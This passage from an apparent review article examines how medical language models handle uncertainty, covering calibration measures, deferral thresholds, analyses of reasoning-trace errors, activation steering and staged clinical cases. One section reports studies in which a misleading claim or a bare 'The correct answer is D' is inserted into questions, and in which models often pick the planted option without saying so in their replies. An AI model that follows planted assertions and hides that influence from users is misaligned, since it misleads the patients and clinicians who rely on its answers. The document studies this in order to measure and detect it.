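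| Model | Answerable questions right | "None of the above" when correct | "I don't know" when correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | about 65% | 19.1% | 25.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | about 91% | 67.8% | 56.2% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 94.6% | 73.9% | 8.6% |

Different prompts probably explain most of why GPT-6 Sol did so much worse than its predecessor, and even worse than GPT-4.1 nano, at identifying questions with no answer. A real difference in ability that large would be odd. Nazzal required each reply to include a judgment on whether more information was needed, which signals that a question may be unanswerable. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho only asked which option was correct. Nazzal's requirement may also have lowered accuracy on the answerable questions, since GPT-5.5 got fewer of them right. Running GPT-6 Sol with both prompts would show whether the prompts explain the difference.

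GPT-6 Sol also gave a probability for each option. In 180 of its 237 errors, it gave its chosen answer a probability of at least 0.9. However, 148 of the 237 errors were on questions whose correct answer was "I don't know", so at least 91 of the 180 highly confident errors were on these questions. Some of them are about the Glianorex, a fictional organ, so MetaMedQA probably exaggerates how often GPT-6 Sol would be confidently wrong in practice. The malformed questions are more realistic, since clinicians often get a referral without the scan it mentions.

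### Stated confidence on ordinary exam questions

*Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve models on 1,965 questions from five specialties. Of these, 655 came from 2023 licensing exams and the rest were GPT-4 rewordings, two for each original, so the set contains less independent evidence than its size suggests. Each model gave its confidence by dividing 100% among the four answer options. The table shows six of the twelve models, all now obsolete.

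| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence when right | Mean confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.0% | 70.5% | 67.4% |
| GPT-4o | 73.8% | 64.4% | 59.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 63.4% | 59.5% | 53.6% |
| Gemini | 59.1% | 87.2% | 85.5% |
| Qwen2-72B | 57.8% | 58.6% | 56.5% |
| Qwen2-7B | 46.0% | 74.4% | 76.4% |

Across all twelve models, confidence averaged 76.1% on right answers and 74.4% on wrong ones. The abstract gives the difference as 0.6% to 5.4%, but in the group's own table the difference is 5.9 points for Llama 3 70B, and four models are slightly more confident when wrong.

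Gemini, GPT-4o and Qwen2-72B lacked discrimination, meaning the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Omar and colleagues discuss their results mainly as overconfidence, which fits Gemini, whose average confidence was 27 points above its accuracy. But GPT-4o was underconfident, with an average confidence of 63% and an accuracy of 74%. Qwen2-72B's average confidence (57.7%) almost exactly matched its accuracy (57.8%), yet its confidence in any particular answer was almost no help in judging whether that answer was right.

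The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one (ties count as half). A value of 0.5 means that confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and 1 means that it separates them perfectly. GPT-4o's average confidence was 5.4 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones, but its confidence varied by about 15 points within each group. If the scores were roughly bell-shaped, that corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.60. On MetaMedQA, GPT-5.5 reached 0.82 and GPT-6 Sol 0.80. Although the questions and prompts differed from those used with GPT-4o, an improvement this large is probably real.

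### Calibration error and confident errors

Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, published in August, used two measures that often appear together. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into ten bins by confidence and compares confidence with accuracy in each:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{10} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\bigr|$$

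where $n_m$ is the number of answers in bin $m$ and $n$ is the total. The unsafe confident error rate (UCER) is the share of all questions that a model gets wrong with a confidence of at least 0.8.

Suppose a model answers 20 questions. It gives 15 answers a confidence of 0.9 and gets 12 of them right, and it gives five answers a confidence of 0.6 and gets two right. Then

$$\text{ECE} = \tfrac{15}{20}\,|0.80 - 0.90| + \tfrac{5}{20}\,|0.40 - 0.60| = 0.125, \qquad \text{UCER} = \tfrac{3}{20} = 0.15$$

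If the model instead gave every answer a confidence of 0.79, its UCER would be zero, but it would still make the same six errors, and nobody could tell from its confidence which answers to check. A low UCER is therefore a good sign only if the model is still confident when it is right.

The group ran 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams in two versions. The first added warnings to the prompt, ranging from a note that some clinical details might be incomplete to a statement that the information might be insufficient for a certain diagnosis. The second replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". Neither version removed any details from the cases, although the paper's subtitle refers to missing clinical information.

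| Model | Accuracy, right option listed | Mean confidence | UCER | Chose "insufficient information", right option removed | Mean confidence | UCER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% | 80.9% | 3.4% | 19.2% | 69.1% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 90.9% | 18.0% | 38.2% | 86.3% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 70.6% | 90.1% | 24.8% | 36.8% | 87.1% | 42.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 49.8% | 98.7% | 49.8% | 23.8% | 99.8% | 76.0% |

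(The table leaves out Llama 3 8B, whose published results include more confident wrong answers than wrong answers. There is also a small error for GPT-4o. Its ECE on the unchanged questions is 0.119, but ECE can't be smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy, which is 0.125.)

The warnings barely lowered the models' confidence. With the strongest warning, GPT-4o's average confidence fell from 90.9% to 89.5% and GPT-5's from 80.9% to 79.8%. Tahermazandarani and colleagues conclude that models don't take signs of uncertainty into account. But the warnings were false, because the questions were as complete as before, and accuracy stayed about the same, so steady confidence was arguably appropriate. The warning also had some effect on GPT-4o's confident errors, since its UCER fell from 18.0% to 13.0%.

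Removing the right option is a better test because the model's usual answer is gone. GPT-5's average confidence fell by 12 points, GPT-4o's fell by less than 5, and Mistral's rose slightly. GPT-5 still chose a wrong option on 81% of the questions, but it gave only about 23% of these wrong answers a confidence of 0.8 or more. GPT-4o did so for about 69% of its wrong answers. A user who saw the confidence score next to each answer would get much more warning from GPT-5, even though it made more errors.

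The wording of the replacement option probably made GPT-5 look worse than it was. The question still contains enough information to determine the answer, even though that answer is missing from the list, so an examinee who knows it might reject the statement that the information is insufficient. Guo and colleagues found that GPT-5.2's choices depended heavily on how such options were worded.

### Cases with details deleted

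Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, took 50 conversations from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of medical chats, and deleted the second half of the user's last message in each. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each replied to all 50. A good reply had to acknowledge the gap, express suitable doubt or ask a question, so the study measures tone.

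The share of replies judged appropriate depended on who scored them. Two independent clinicians rated 50 of the 200 replies and judged 52% and 70% of them appropriate. Four LLM judges rated between 66% and 84% of the same replies appropriate, 76% on average. The models therefore answered as if nothing were missing in somewhere between a sixth and a half of these replies. The LLM judges also tended to favor their own company's model, enough to change which of the four models looked most careful.

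The deletions were crude. The 50 replies came from 33 shortened messages, of which 24 broke off mid-word, 14 were still answerable and 7 asked for rewriting or office work. Afrasyab judged that 28 of the replies concerned a clinical question with relevant information actually missing. Of those 28, the clinicians approved 46% and 68%, and the LLM judges approved 79% on average. The gap between clinicians and LLM judges was larger on these better cases than on all 50, though 28 replies are weak evidence. It suggests that studies that use an LLM to score tone will underestimate overconfidence.

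### Whether self-knowledge is one ability

Nazzal (2026), in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, objects to the claim that models lack metacognition. Nazzal argues that noticing a missing option, recognizing an unanswerable question, and being less sure when wrong are separate abilities, and that a model can be good at one and bad at another.

To test confidence on its own, Nazzal wrote a program that built 45 short cases in which the patient's memory trouble came from either probable Alzheimer's disease or depression. The cases covered five levels of evidence, from strongly favoring Alzheimer's to strongly favoring depression, and the information in them was clear, conflicting, or missing something important. Each case appeared with three prompts, for 135 trials. In 27 trials the evidence was balanced, so there was no right answer. The main model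 was GPT-4.1 nano.

The model got 93.5% of the other 108 trials right with an average confidence of 78.4%, so it was underconfident overall. Its confidence fell sensibly, from 85% in cases with strong, clear evidence to 64% in balanced cases with missing information. Leaving out information lowered confidence by about 5 points after adjustment for the strength of the evidence, but conflicting information lowered it by only 0.1 points. Most of the errors came from cases that moderately favored Alzheimer's but had conflicting signs of depression. The model got 4 of those 9 trials right, with an average confidence of 72.8%.

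Conflicting evidence is common in real patients, so this failure would matter if it were confirmed. But the nine trials used only three cases, each shown three times, and the model's AUROC of 0.88 depends on just seven errors in the whole experiment. Nazzal also set the right answers by assigning a weight to each finding, so an "error" in a borderline case could be a reasonable disagreement about the weights. GPT-5.5 made no errors, so this test can't show whether its confidence would fall when it is wrong.

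The reanalysis of MetaMedQA shows how little we can infer about other questions from the 45 cases. GPT-4.1 nano's confidence barely separated correct from incorrect answers on MetaMedQA (AUROC 0.58). GPT-5.5 did much better in both discrimination and calibration, with an ECE of 0.062 against nano's 0.276 and a Brier score of 0.112 against 0.318, but its average confidence in incorrect answers was still high.

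The reanalysis doesn't give much support to the idea of separate abilities, though, because the stronger model was better at everything. The table from Tahermazandarani and colleagues has a clearer example, in which GPT-5 was far better calibrated than GPT-4o on ordinary questions but chose "insufficient information" half as often when the right option was missing. GPT-6 Sol likewise detected most missing answers on MetaMedQA but almost none of the unanswerable questions. Nazzal therefore seems to be right that a model can do well on one of these measures and poorly on another, so a good score on one is weak evidence of a good score on the others. Some of the difference may come from how each test words its options.

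### Radiologists and the option not to answer

A test can also penalize confident errors directly. The CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India did this in the second version of RadLE ("Radiology's Last Exam"), a set of difficult imaging cases. The first version measured accuracy, and radiologists scored 83%, trainees 45% and Gemini 3.0 Pro 51% (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*).

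In the second version, each answer comes with a confidence from 0 to 4. A right answer with high confidence earns full points, a wrong one with high confidence loses as many, and "I don't know" scores zero. On 200 cases worth up to 2,000 points in total, radiologists scored 988.7 and the best of 16 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 758, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model and nearly matched the radiologists' accuracy. It scored at most 758 once confidence counted, so most of the gap between it and the radiologists must come from how each used the confidence scale and the option not to answer.

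Models with downloadable weights and models trained for medicine tried nearly every case and were often wrong, usually with medium or high confidence. The scoring makes this expensive. An answer with chance $p$ of being right and $s$ points at stake earns on average

$$p\,s - (1-p)\,s = (2p-1)\,s$$

which is negative whenever $p$ is below one half. A model that is right on 30% of its doubtful cases loses an average of 0.4 of the stake each time it answers one. The CRASH Lab found that several models would have scored much higher by answering less often.

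Not every model behaved this way. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was the best at handing uncertain cases to a human. The Decoder attributes a recent fall in the model's hallucinations to its refusing to answer more often. This suggests developers can change this behavior without first making a model much better at diagnosis.

### What a confidence threshold catches

Deferring answers below a confidence threshold is a form of selective prediction. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Chow, who in 1970 worked out how to balance the cost of errors against the cost of rejecting a case. In its simplest form, if an uncaught error costs $E$ and a referral costs $R$, a case should go to a clinician when

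$$(1-p)\,E > R, \qquad \text{that is, when } p < 1 - \frac{R}{E}$$

where $p$ is the chance that the model is right. If an error is 20 times as costly as a referral, the threshold is 0.95. The rule assumes that $p$ is accurate, which is where calibration matters.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 cases and gets 850 right. A hospital measures sample consistency over 15 runs of each case and accepts the most common answer if at least 12 runs agree. Of the 150 wrong answers, 90 vary between runs and 60 are the same every time.

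| Most common answer | Cases | Sent to a clinician | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 850 | 100 | 750 |
| Wrong, varies between runs | 90 | 80 | 10 |
| Wrong, same in every run | 60 | 0 | 60 |

The rule sends 180 cases back to clinicians and catches 80 of the 150 errors (53%). Clinicians would find an error in nearly half of the cases they received, which is a good use of their time. But 70 errors remain among the 820 accepted answers, an error rate of 8.5%. Agreement is 1.00 for 60 of these errors, so asking the model 100 times instead of 15 would not expose them.

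A stricter threshold doesn't help with these errors either. Suppose the hospital requires all 15 runs to agree, and this sends back 290 right answers and all 90 variable errors. That leaves 620 accepted answers, of which 60 are wrong. The error rate among accepted answers rises to 9.7% because the stricter rule removes many right answers but only ten more wrong ones. Whether real models behave like this depends on how many of their errors repeat in every run, which Kim and colleagues didn't report for the overconfident models in their first round.

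### Published results on deferral

This calculation can be done with real results for GPT-6 Sol, using a threshold of 0.9 and stated probabilities instead of repeated runs. PubMedQA asks for a yes, no or maybe answer to a research question, based on the abstract of a paper. DiagnosisArena consists of hard cases from journals, presented here with four answer options. The counts are calculated from the percentages that Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho published.

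| Test | Questions | Sent back | Errors caught | Errors accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMedQA | 1,373 | 93 (7%) | 57 of 237 (24%) | 180 |
| PubMedQA | 500 | 129 (26%) | 57 of 109 (52%) | 52 |
| DiagnosisArena | 915 | 264 (29%) | 103 of 161 (64%) | 58 |

The threshold worked best on the hard diagnostic cases, where the accepted answers were 91% accurate, compared with 82% for all answers. This is encouraging for diagnostic support, but GPT-6 Sol only had to pick from a list, and it may have seen some of the cases in training because they were published before the test.

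On MetaMedQA the threshold had little effect because GPT-6 Sol gave 93% of its answers a probability of at least 0.9. Ranking the answers by their stated probability worked better. Accepting only the most confident 53% gave an accuracy of 94.2%, and would send back about 650 questions, including about 195 of the 237 that the model got wrong. A hospital would have to find the right threshold from its own cases, since the stated probability can't be read as the actual chance that an answer is correct.

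The same paper mainly studies Jev, a program that assigns probabilities to fixed options without writing text. Its results show that better calibration alone doesn't improve deferral. On MetaMedQA, Jev's ECE was 0.063, against 0.146 for GPT-6 Sol, and it gave a probability of 0.9 or more to only 48 of its 346 wrong answers. But only 53% of its answers met that threshold, and 93.4% of those were correct, slightly below GPT-6 Sol's accuracy when about 53% of its answers were accepted too. On DiagnosisArena, only 75.9% of the answers Jev gave at the same threshold were correct, so a hospital that had chosen the threshold using exam questions would have greatly overestimated Jev's accuracy on difficult cases.

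Weaker models can also make fewer errors if they refer most questions to a clinician. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) measured confidence as the difference in probability between a model's top two options. A Qwen model got 43.9% of the English questions wrong. Answering only the 20% where it was most confident, and referring the rest, would have cut its error rate to 9.8%. Answering the most confident 60% would have cut it to 30.8%. In Arabic, answering only the most confident 20% would have reduced Qwen's error rate from 57.0% to 35.4%. Jais, the other model, was still wrong on 44.8% of its most confident 20% in English and 54.3% in Arabic. The questions in the two languages came from different collections, so the gap between languages may reflect the questions' difficulty as well as the language.

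## What reasoning traces and internal measurements show about the causes

Confidence scores can help a hospital choose which answers to check, but they don't show why a model gets a case wrong. Sim and Chen (2025) found in *Critique of impure reason* that remarkably few studies look at how medical LLMs reach their answers rather than how often they are right. Most of the available evidence comes from reasoning traces, the text a reasoning model writes before it answers. Some comes from the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text.

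### Three proposed causes

The most common proposed explanation is the Einstellung account of Kim and colleagues, in which frequent word patterns in the training text outweigh a rare fact.

Another proposal is that models lack a working picture of the body. A physician can imagine a cuff on a forehead and see that it wouldn't work, but a model that has learned only from descriptions might have no equivalent check.

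The last proposed cause is test scoring that rewards guessing. On a test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know", a blind guess among four options earns 0.25 points on average. Developers who train or choose models by such scores will favor models that always answer.

These proposals are mostly compatible. Incentives could explain why a model answers when it should decline, but not why it picks one wrong diagnosis over another. Reliance on frequent patterns could explain that choice, and the lack of an internal representation of the body could explain why later reasoning doesn't correct it. Showing that any of these causes errors would require changing the suspected cause and checking whether the errors change too. Finding errors that fit a proposed cause is much weaker evidence, because the same error often fits more than one.

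### How GPT-5 went wrong on MedEinst

Chen and colleagues had GPT-5 sort its own MedEinst errors and those of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B by how the written reasoning handled the one finding that should have changed the diagnosis. An error is "blindness" if the reasoning never mentions the finding, "underthinking" if it mentions the finding but gives it too little weight, and "overthinking" if it explains the finding away, for example by inventing a mechanism that makes it fit the wrong diagnosis. Human experts checked a subset of the labels and largely agreed with them.

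For GPT-5, the figures are 35% blindness, 43% underthinking and 22% overthinking. These are probably shares of all its errors, since they add up to 100%. If so, GPT-5 mentioned the decisive finding in about two thirds of its errors but kept the old diagnosis. However, the paper's introduction describes the last two figures as shares of the cases in which GPT-5 acknowledged the finding. That would make them 28% and 14% of all errors and leave 23% without a type. The appendix gives no counts or denominator to show which reading is correct.

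Chen and colleagues attribute the errors to strong expectations learned from training data. They note that models did especially badly with pulmonary embolism and early HIV infection, whose symptoms overlap with those of common conditions such as flu and anxiety. This fits the frequency account, but they infer the expectations from the errors and don't measure how often each disease appears in training text. Their data would allow a partial check. If frequency drives the errors, models should fail more often when the correct diagnosis in the trap case is the rarer of the two diagnoses than when it is the more common.

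The group's remedy, ECR-Agent, also provides a rough test of the cause, because it makes a model list every finding first, which should prevent most errors caused by overlooked findings. Without its stored cases, ECR-Agent raised the share of traps solved by only about six percentage points. This small gain suggests that overlooked findings are not the main problem, although the underlying model was Qwen3-32B, whose mix of error types may differ from GPT-5's.

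### DeepSeek-R1's seven errors

In *Medical reasoning in LLMs*, Moëll, Sand Aronsson and Akbar (2025) ran DeepSeek-R1 once on 100 randomly chosen MedQA questions, and it got 93 right. They broke the reasoning trace for each of the seven errors into decision points, which a clinician compared with good medical practice.

Most of the errors came late in otherwise sensible reasoning. R1 recognized a blocked leg artery but chose surgery without first giving heparin, which keeps a clot from growing. It identified porphyria cutanea tarda, a skin disease, but because the patient's iron stores looked normal, it chose the alternative drug instead of drawing blood, the standard treatment. For a five-week-old with an open vessel near the heart, it chose surgery when the right first step was a drug. These errors look more like confusion about which treatment comes first than fixation on a familiar diagnosis.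 They could also come from missing knowledge, since a model that has wrongly learned that the drug no longer works at five weeks can reason correctly from there to surgery.

Moëll and colleagues describe several of the errors as human biases, such as anchoring, and acknowledge that this is speculative. In their main example of anchoring, a three-week-old is vomiting bile, and they say R1 fixated on a blocked duodenum. But they also report that the trace settled on the right answer, a misplaced part of the pancreas, and that the model then output the letter for the blocked duodenum. If so, the decisive mistake came after the reasoning, and anchoring in the trace doesn't explain it.

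GPT-4o got six of the seven questions right on May 28, 2025, so the questions don't seem to mislead LLMs in general. R1 might have solved some of them on a second attempt.

R1's reasoning traces averaged 8,118 characters for wrong answers and 3,648 for right ones. Moëll and colleagues propose that a trace under 5,000 characters could indicate a reliable answer. If the lengths in each group were roughly bell-shaped, this cutoff would flag about 5 of the 7 wrong answers as unreliable, along with about 24 of the 93 right ones. It would probably do worse on new questions, because the researchers chose it after seeing these results. Here too, hard questions could explain both the long traces and the errors.

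### What was left of o1's errors

Liu, Liu and Wright traced each of the 63 MedQA questions that o1 got wrong in January 2025 to the question bank it came from (*Benchmark Integrity and Reasoning-Trace Errors in Medical Question Answering*, published in the medical informatics journal *JMIR*, 2026). Fourteen lacked a figure needed to answer them, and 12 were ambiguous in ways that the bank had since corrected. One of the 12 asked about the cause of an infant's heart murmur. The bank later added that the infant had muscle spasms during a blood pressure reading, which point to a specific genetic deletion.

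So 41% of o1's apparent errors reveal little about its reasoning. Neither o1 nor o3-mini pointed out a problem with any of the 26 faulty questions, while GPT-5.2 Pro pointed one out in six. This fits the incentive account, though some of the questions don't mention the missing figure, and the ambiguous ones can look complete.

Two reviewers sorted the other 37 errors by type, adjusting their categories as they went. They then gave the same 37 questions to three other models, including DeepSeek-R1.

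| Type of error | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Misjudging which findings matter | 11 | 3 |
| Choosing the wrong treatment | 11 | 8 |
| Failing to connect findings with a disease mechanism | 5 | 7 |
| Skipping a necessary diagnostic step | 4 | 1 |
| Ethics or statistics | 6 | 4 |
| Total | 37 | 23 |

The third row best fits the explanation that models lack an internal picture of how the body works. In one case, o1 overlooked that a certain tumor reduces stomach acid, which impairs iron absorption. A model should find that link if it can work out how organs affect each other, but also if it has simply read about it, and the written reasoning isn't enough to tell the two apart.

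An error from the first row is hard to reconcile with the frequency account. The patient was a 76-year-old man with lung cancer, and o1 focused on his asbestos exposure while neglecting his weight loss and decades of heavy smoking. It gave too much weight to the unusual detail and too little to the common pattern, the reverse of what happens on MedEinst. Asbestos and lung disease also appear together often in medical texts, so the frequency account could still explain this error. But it could then explain both too much and too little attention to an unusual detail, and only counts of the training text could test it.

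### Changing a model from the inside

Each layer of an LLM turns every piece of text into a long list of numbers, called activations. When a developer publishes a model's weights, researchers can read these numbers and also change them while the model is answering. For the second half of the *JMIR* study, Liu and colleagues did this with an 8-billion-parameter model trained to imitate R1:

1. They recorded the activations at one layer while the model processed chat logs, general reasoning and R1's correct solutions to MedQA training questions.
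2. They trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each list as a combination of a few "features" from a large set. Ideally, each feature represents one recognizable concept.
3. They ranked the features by how strongly they responded near words typical of reasoning, and reviewed the top 100 by hand.
4. They artificially strengthened leading features while the model answered test questions.

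Accuracy on MedQA rose from 56.8% to 59.7%. Doubling the strength gave 58.9% accuracy and much longer traces. Within each setting, trace length did not correlate significantly with accuracy, unlike in the study of R1's seven errors.

The group matched the features to types of error, such as giving too much weight to distractors, but the errors came from o1 and the features from a different, much smaller model. The group also did not strengthen random features for comparison, so the gain might have nothing to do with reasoning.

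Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) show in *Interpretability without actionability* why the effects of suppressing relevant concepts should be compared with those of suppressing random ones. They asked two small models to spot urgent problems in 400 patient messages. In one model, Steerling-8B, suppressing concepts related to hazards corrected 17 of 85 missed hazards, while suppressing random concepts corrected 26. Both changes also made the model miss more than half of the 47 hazards it had previously caught. In the other model, Qwen 2.5 7B, strengthening sparse-autoencoder features changed none of the results on the hazard cases.

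Basu and colleagues also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of activations, to separate hazardous messages from harmless ones. It reached an AUROC of 0.98 on Qwen's activations, although Qwen's replies identified only 45% of the hazards (73% when a better program parsed them). They conclude that the model's activations contain information about hazards that the model fails to use in its replies.

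This may be too strong, because the probe could have relied partly on where the messages came from. Physicians wrote half of them, and the other half came from real Medicaid patients. The physicians' half contained 132 of the 144 hazards, and the patients' half contained 188 of the 256 harmless messages. A probe that recognized only which half a message came from would reach an AUROC of about 0.83. The probe also did nearly as well (0.95) on an early layer, which suggests that simple cues in the wording helped.

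The most successful intervention corrected 19 of Qwen's 79 missed hazards and made the model miss 4 of the 65 it had caught. But the group's comparison of methods counts only hazardous messages, so a change that made the model call every message an emergency would get a perfect score.

*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026), a separate study by an Amazon researcher, looked at errors on questions that a model usually gets right. Llama 3.1 8B answered each of 10,178 MedQA questions ten times. About 31% of its wrong answers were on questions where at least six of the ten answers were right, compared with 16% for Qwen 2.5 7B. Missing knowledge is unlikely to explain these errors, and taking the most common of the ten answers removes all of them. Most errors, however, were on questions that the models got right less often, where a majority vote helps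 much less.

Liu calls an error "overthinking" if the model usually solves the question and the trace has at least 200 tokens. Nearly all wrong traces met that minimum, so the label doesn't mean that a trace was unusually long. A probe distinguished these errors from others with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always choosing the larger group. (The abstract gives 71.6% as the balanced accuracy, but the main text gives 62.3%.) The probe did much worse on activations from before the answer began, so the difference seems to develop as the model writes.

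Liu then tried 29 ways of shifting Llama's activations in a fixed direction, and none reliably improved accuracy. Removing the direction that marked these errors lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while removing random directions had almost no effect. The signal the probe detected was therefore entangled with processing that correct answers depend on. A more flexible change, learned by a small network, raised accuracy by 2.8 points, correcting 140 answers but making 104 correct ones wrong. Asking Llama to criticize and revise its own answer lowered accuracy from 68.9% to 63.0%, which suggests that routinely asking a model "could you be wrong?" may not fix errors.

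### How misleading context enters the reasoning

Linzmayer and Elhadad compared invented evidence with bare assertion on 8,627 MedMisBench questions in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (September 2026). They followed the answer options with either a false medical claim supporting a wrong option or a sentence that simply named that option as correct, such as "The correct answer is D". The table shows how often each model chose that option.

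| Model | Nothing added | Invented evidence | Bare assertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-14B (a smaller model trained on R1's output) | 12.0% | 62.8% | 73.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.1% | 42.6% | 62.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.2% | 21.5% | 48.6% |

Bare assertion worked better on all three models, by 10 to 27 points. One reason may be that a model can check a medical claim against what it has learned, while "The correct answer is D" contains nothing to check. The sentence also looks like part of an answer key, which a cooperative test-taker might follow. The supposed source mattered a great deal, as it did with MedMisBench's own false claims. GPT-5.4 chose the asserted option 71 points more often than normal when the assertion was attributed to a guideline, 53 points more often when it had no source, and 4 points more often when it was attributed to the patient. The guideline version was the most effective,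 even though it should have been the easiest to reject by common sense, since no real guideline could include the answer to an exam question.

To see where the influence enters, Linzmayer and Elhadad selected 40 traces in which R1-14B reached the suggested answer without mentioning the suggestion. Their method works on the text of a trace rather than on activations:

1. Cut the trace after every fourth sentence, producing a series of longer and longer openings.
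2. Place each opening under the original question, without the misleading sentence.
3. Have the model finish the reasoning 30 times and count how often it reaches the suggested answer.

Because the misleading sentence is gone, any increase must come from the opening. With invented evidence, the typical trace led to the wrong answer half the time from about 35% of the way through, compared with 72% for a bare assertion. Invented evidence seems to change the argument early, while an assertion may leave the argument mostly intact and pull the conclusion toward the named option.

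The second part is less certain. Later sentences reveal the answer in ordinary reasoning too, and the experiment had no traces from undisturbed questions for comparison. It also covered only one small model and a deliberately unusual set of traces.

### What a written trace can prove

Cutting and transplanting traces shows that their text can influence the answer, because the model reached the wrong answer from the text alone. Reading a trace proves less. It can show that the model noticed a finding, but a finding the trace leaves out may still have affected the answer, as the suggestions did in those 40 traces. An answer can also contradict the trace before it, as R1's did in the case of the vomiting infant.

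The explanation in a model's reply is even weaker evidence of what caused its answer than its reasoning trace. Linzmayer and Elhadad checked whether traces and replies mentioned the added sentence in a subset of 1,153 questions. gpt-oss-120b left the invented evidence out of 54% of its replies but at most 6% of its traces, so it often considered a claim without mentioning it to the user. GPT-5.4 didn't mention the bare assertion in 87% of its replies, and in 61% of those it chose the asserted option.

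OpenAI doesn't release the full reasoning traces of models such as o1 and GPT-5, so analyses of their errors probably rely on explanations written for the reader. Some of the findings attributed to GPT-5's "blindness" on MedEinst may have appeared in its full trace but not in its explanation.

Access to the trace also makes corrupted answers easier to detect. A small model given gpt-oss-120b's traces and a description of what outside influence looks like caught 78% of the corrupted answers and wrongly flagged 5% of the clean ones. The best detection rate from replies alone was 32%. Both figures are probably optimistic, because the description drew on the same data.

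### Which causes have faced an intervention

The incentive account has the most support from experiments, but only for part of its claim. A warning in the prompt made GPT-4o say it didn't know far more often, and extra training taught GPT-4o mini to reject illogical drug requests. Both results show that instructions or training can partly change a model's tendency to answer regardless, but they don't show that exam-style scoring created that tendency. Testing that would require training two copies of a model under scoring rules that differ only in whether they penalize a wrong answer more than "I don't know".

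The frequency account is based on the pattern of errors. MedEinst changes a detail in a case, which tests how a model responds to that detail but doesn't vary the model's training. Researchers could vary the training by giving small models text in which two findings appear together more or less often, then testing each model on the same case with one finding but not the other. If frequency matters, the models trained on the pairing most often should get that case wrong most often.

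The idea that models lack an internal representation of the body is the hardest to test, because a model can answer any single question correctly if the answer was in its training data. A fairer test would describe an invented change in anatomy, confirm that the model can repeat the description, and then ask about several consequences that no text could have stated.

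## Uncertain cases and the errors of models and clinicians compared

Clinicians also misdiagnose patients, so an LLM's errors matter most where they are more frequent than a clinician's or of a different kind. Few studies give LLMs and clinicians the same test. The comparison is hardest early in a case, when several conditions still fit. Physicians list the conditions that could explain a patient's findings, called a differential diagnosis, and try not to narrow the list until the evidence supports doing so.

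### Cases revealed in stages

In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on 29 vignettes from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Each case presented the patient's history, then examination findings and laboratory results. The model answered questions about the differential diagnosis, then about which tests to order, the final diagnosis and the treatment. Many questions had several right options, and the model had to select all of them. It received the next stage of the case even after a poor answer, so it could still reach the right diagnosis after a bad differential.

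The group ran each case three times during 2025 and collected 16,254 responses. The models ranged from GPT-4o to Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro, all of which now have successors. Overall accuracy was between 81% and 90%. Mass General Brigham, the hospital system behind the study, reported in its press release *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* that every model reached the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time but failed to produce an appropriate differential diagnosis more than 80% of the time.

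These figures come from different scoring rules. Accuracy includes partial credit, while the failure rate is the share of answers that missed a right option or included a wrong one. An analysis on Peter Attia MD, a physician's website, reports accuracy of around 75% for differential diagnosis and 85% to 95% for final diagnosis and management. It also reports failure rates above 80% for differentials and below 40% for final diagnoses. The press release's 90% for final diagnoses therefore probably includes partial credit too.

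Simple arithmetic shows how the rules can diverge so far. If a question has $n$ options and a model judges each one correctly with probability $q$, independently of the others, it fails the question with probability

$$1 - q^n$$

With six options and $q = 0.75$, the failure rate is 82%. With five options and $q = 0.93$, it is 30%. The numbers of options are invented and real errors aren't independent, but the example fits both pairs of published figures. It also means that a model could name five of six listed conditions and still fail. "Failed to produce an appropriate differential" is too harsh a description of that. (The paper itself states only that failure rates "often" exceeded 80%, whereas the press release and Attia's site extend this to all 21 models.)

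Some of the gap is still real. In a regression that allowed for differences between cases, accuracy was about 21 points lower on differential questions than on final diagnoses, even though accuracy is the less strict measure.

Rao and colleagues attribute the gap to clinicians preserving uncertainty while LLMs settle too early on one answer. Their published scores can't confirm this, because a model fails in the same way whether it lists too many conditions or too few. No clinicians took the test, and the group acknowledges that it didn't design the study to compare models with people. Physicians might also do badly if one missing item counted as a failure.

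Nine medical students scored the free-text answers by matching each one to the manual's list of options, with one student per answer. In Science Media Centre Spain's *AI models are still not reliable for unsupervised medical diagnosis*, Susana Manso García, a Spanish general practitioner, praised the study's design but noted that student scoring adds some subjectivity. She added that the cases are public and may have been in the training data, that the models had no access to outside tools, and that the study's new score has not been widely validated. The researchers also left optional reasoning settings off, so the results are closer to the models' minimum performance than to their best.

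### What the PrIME-LLM score adds

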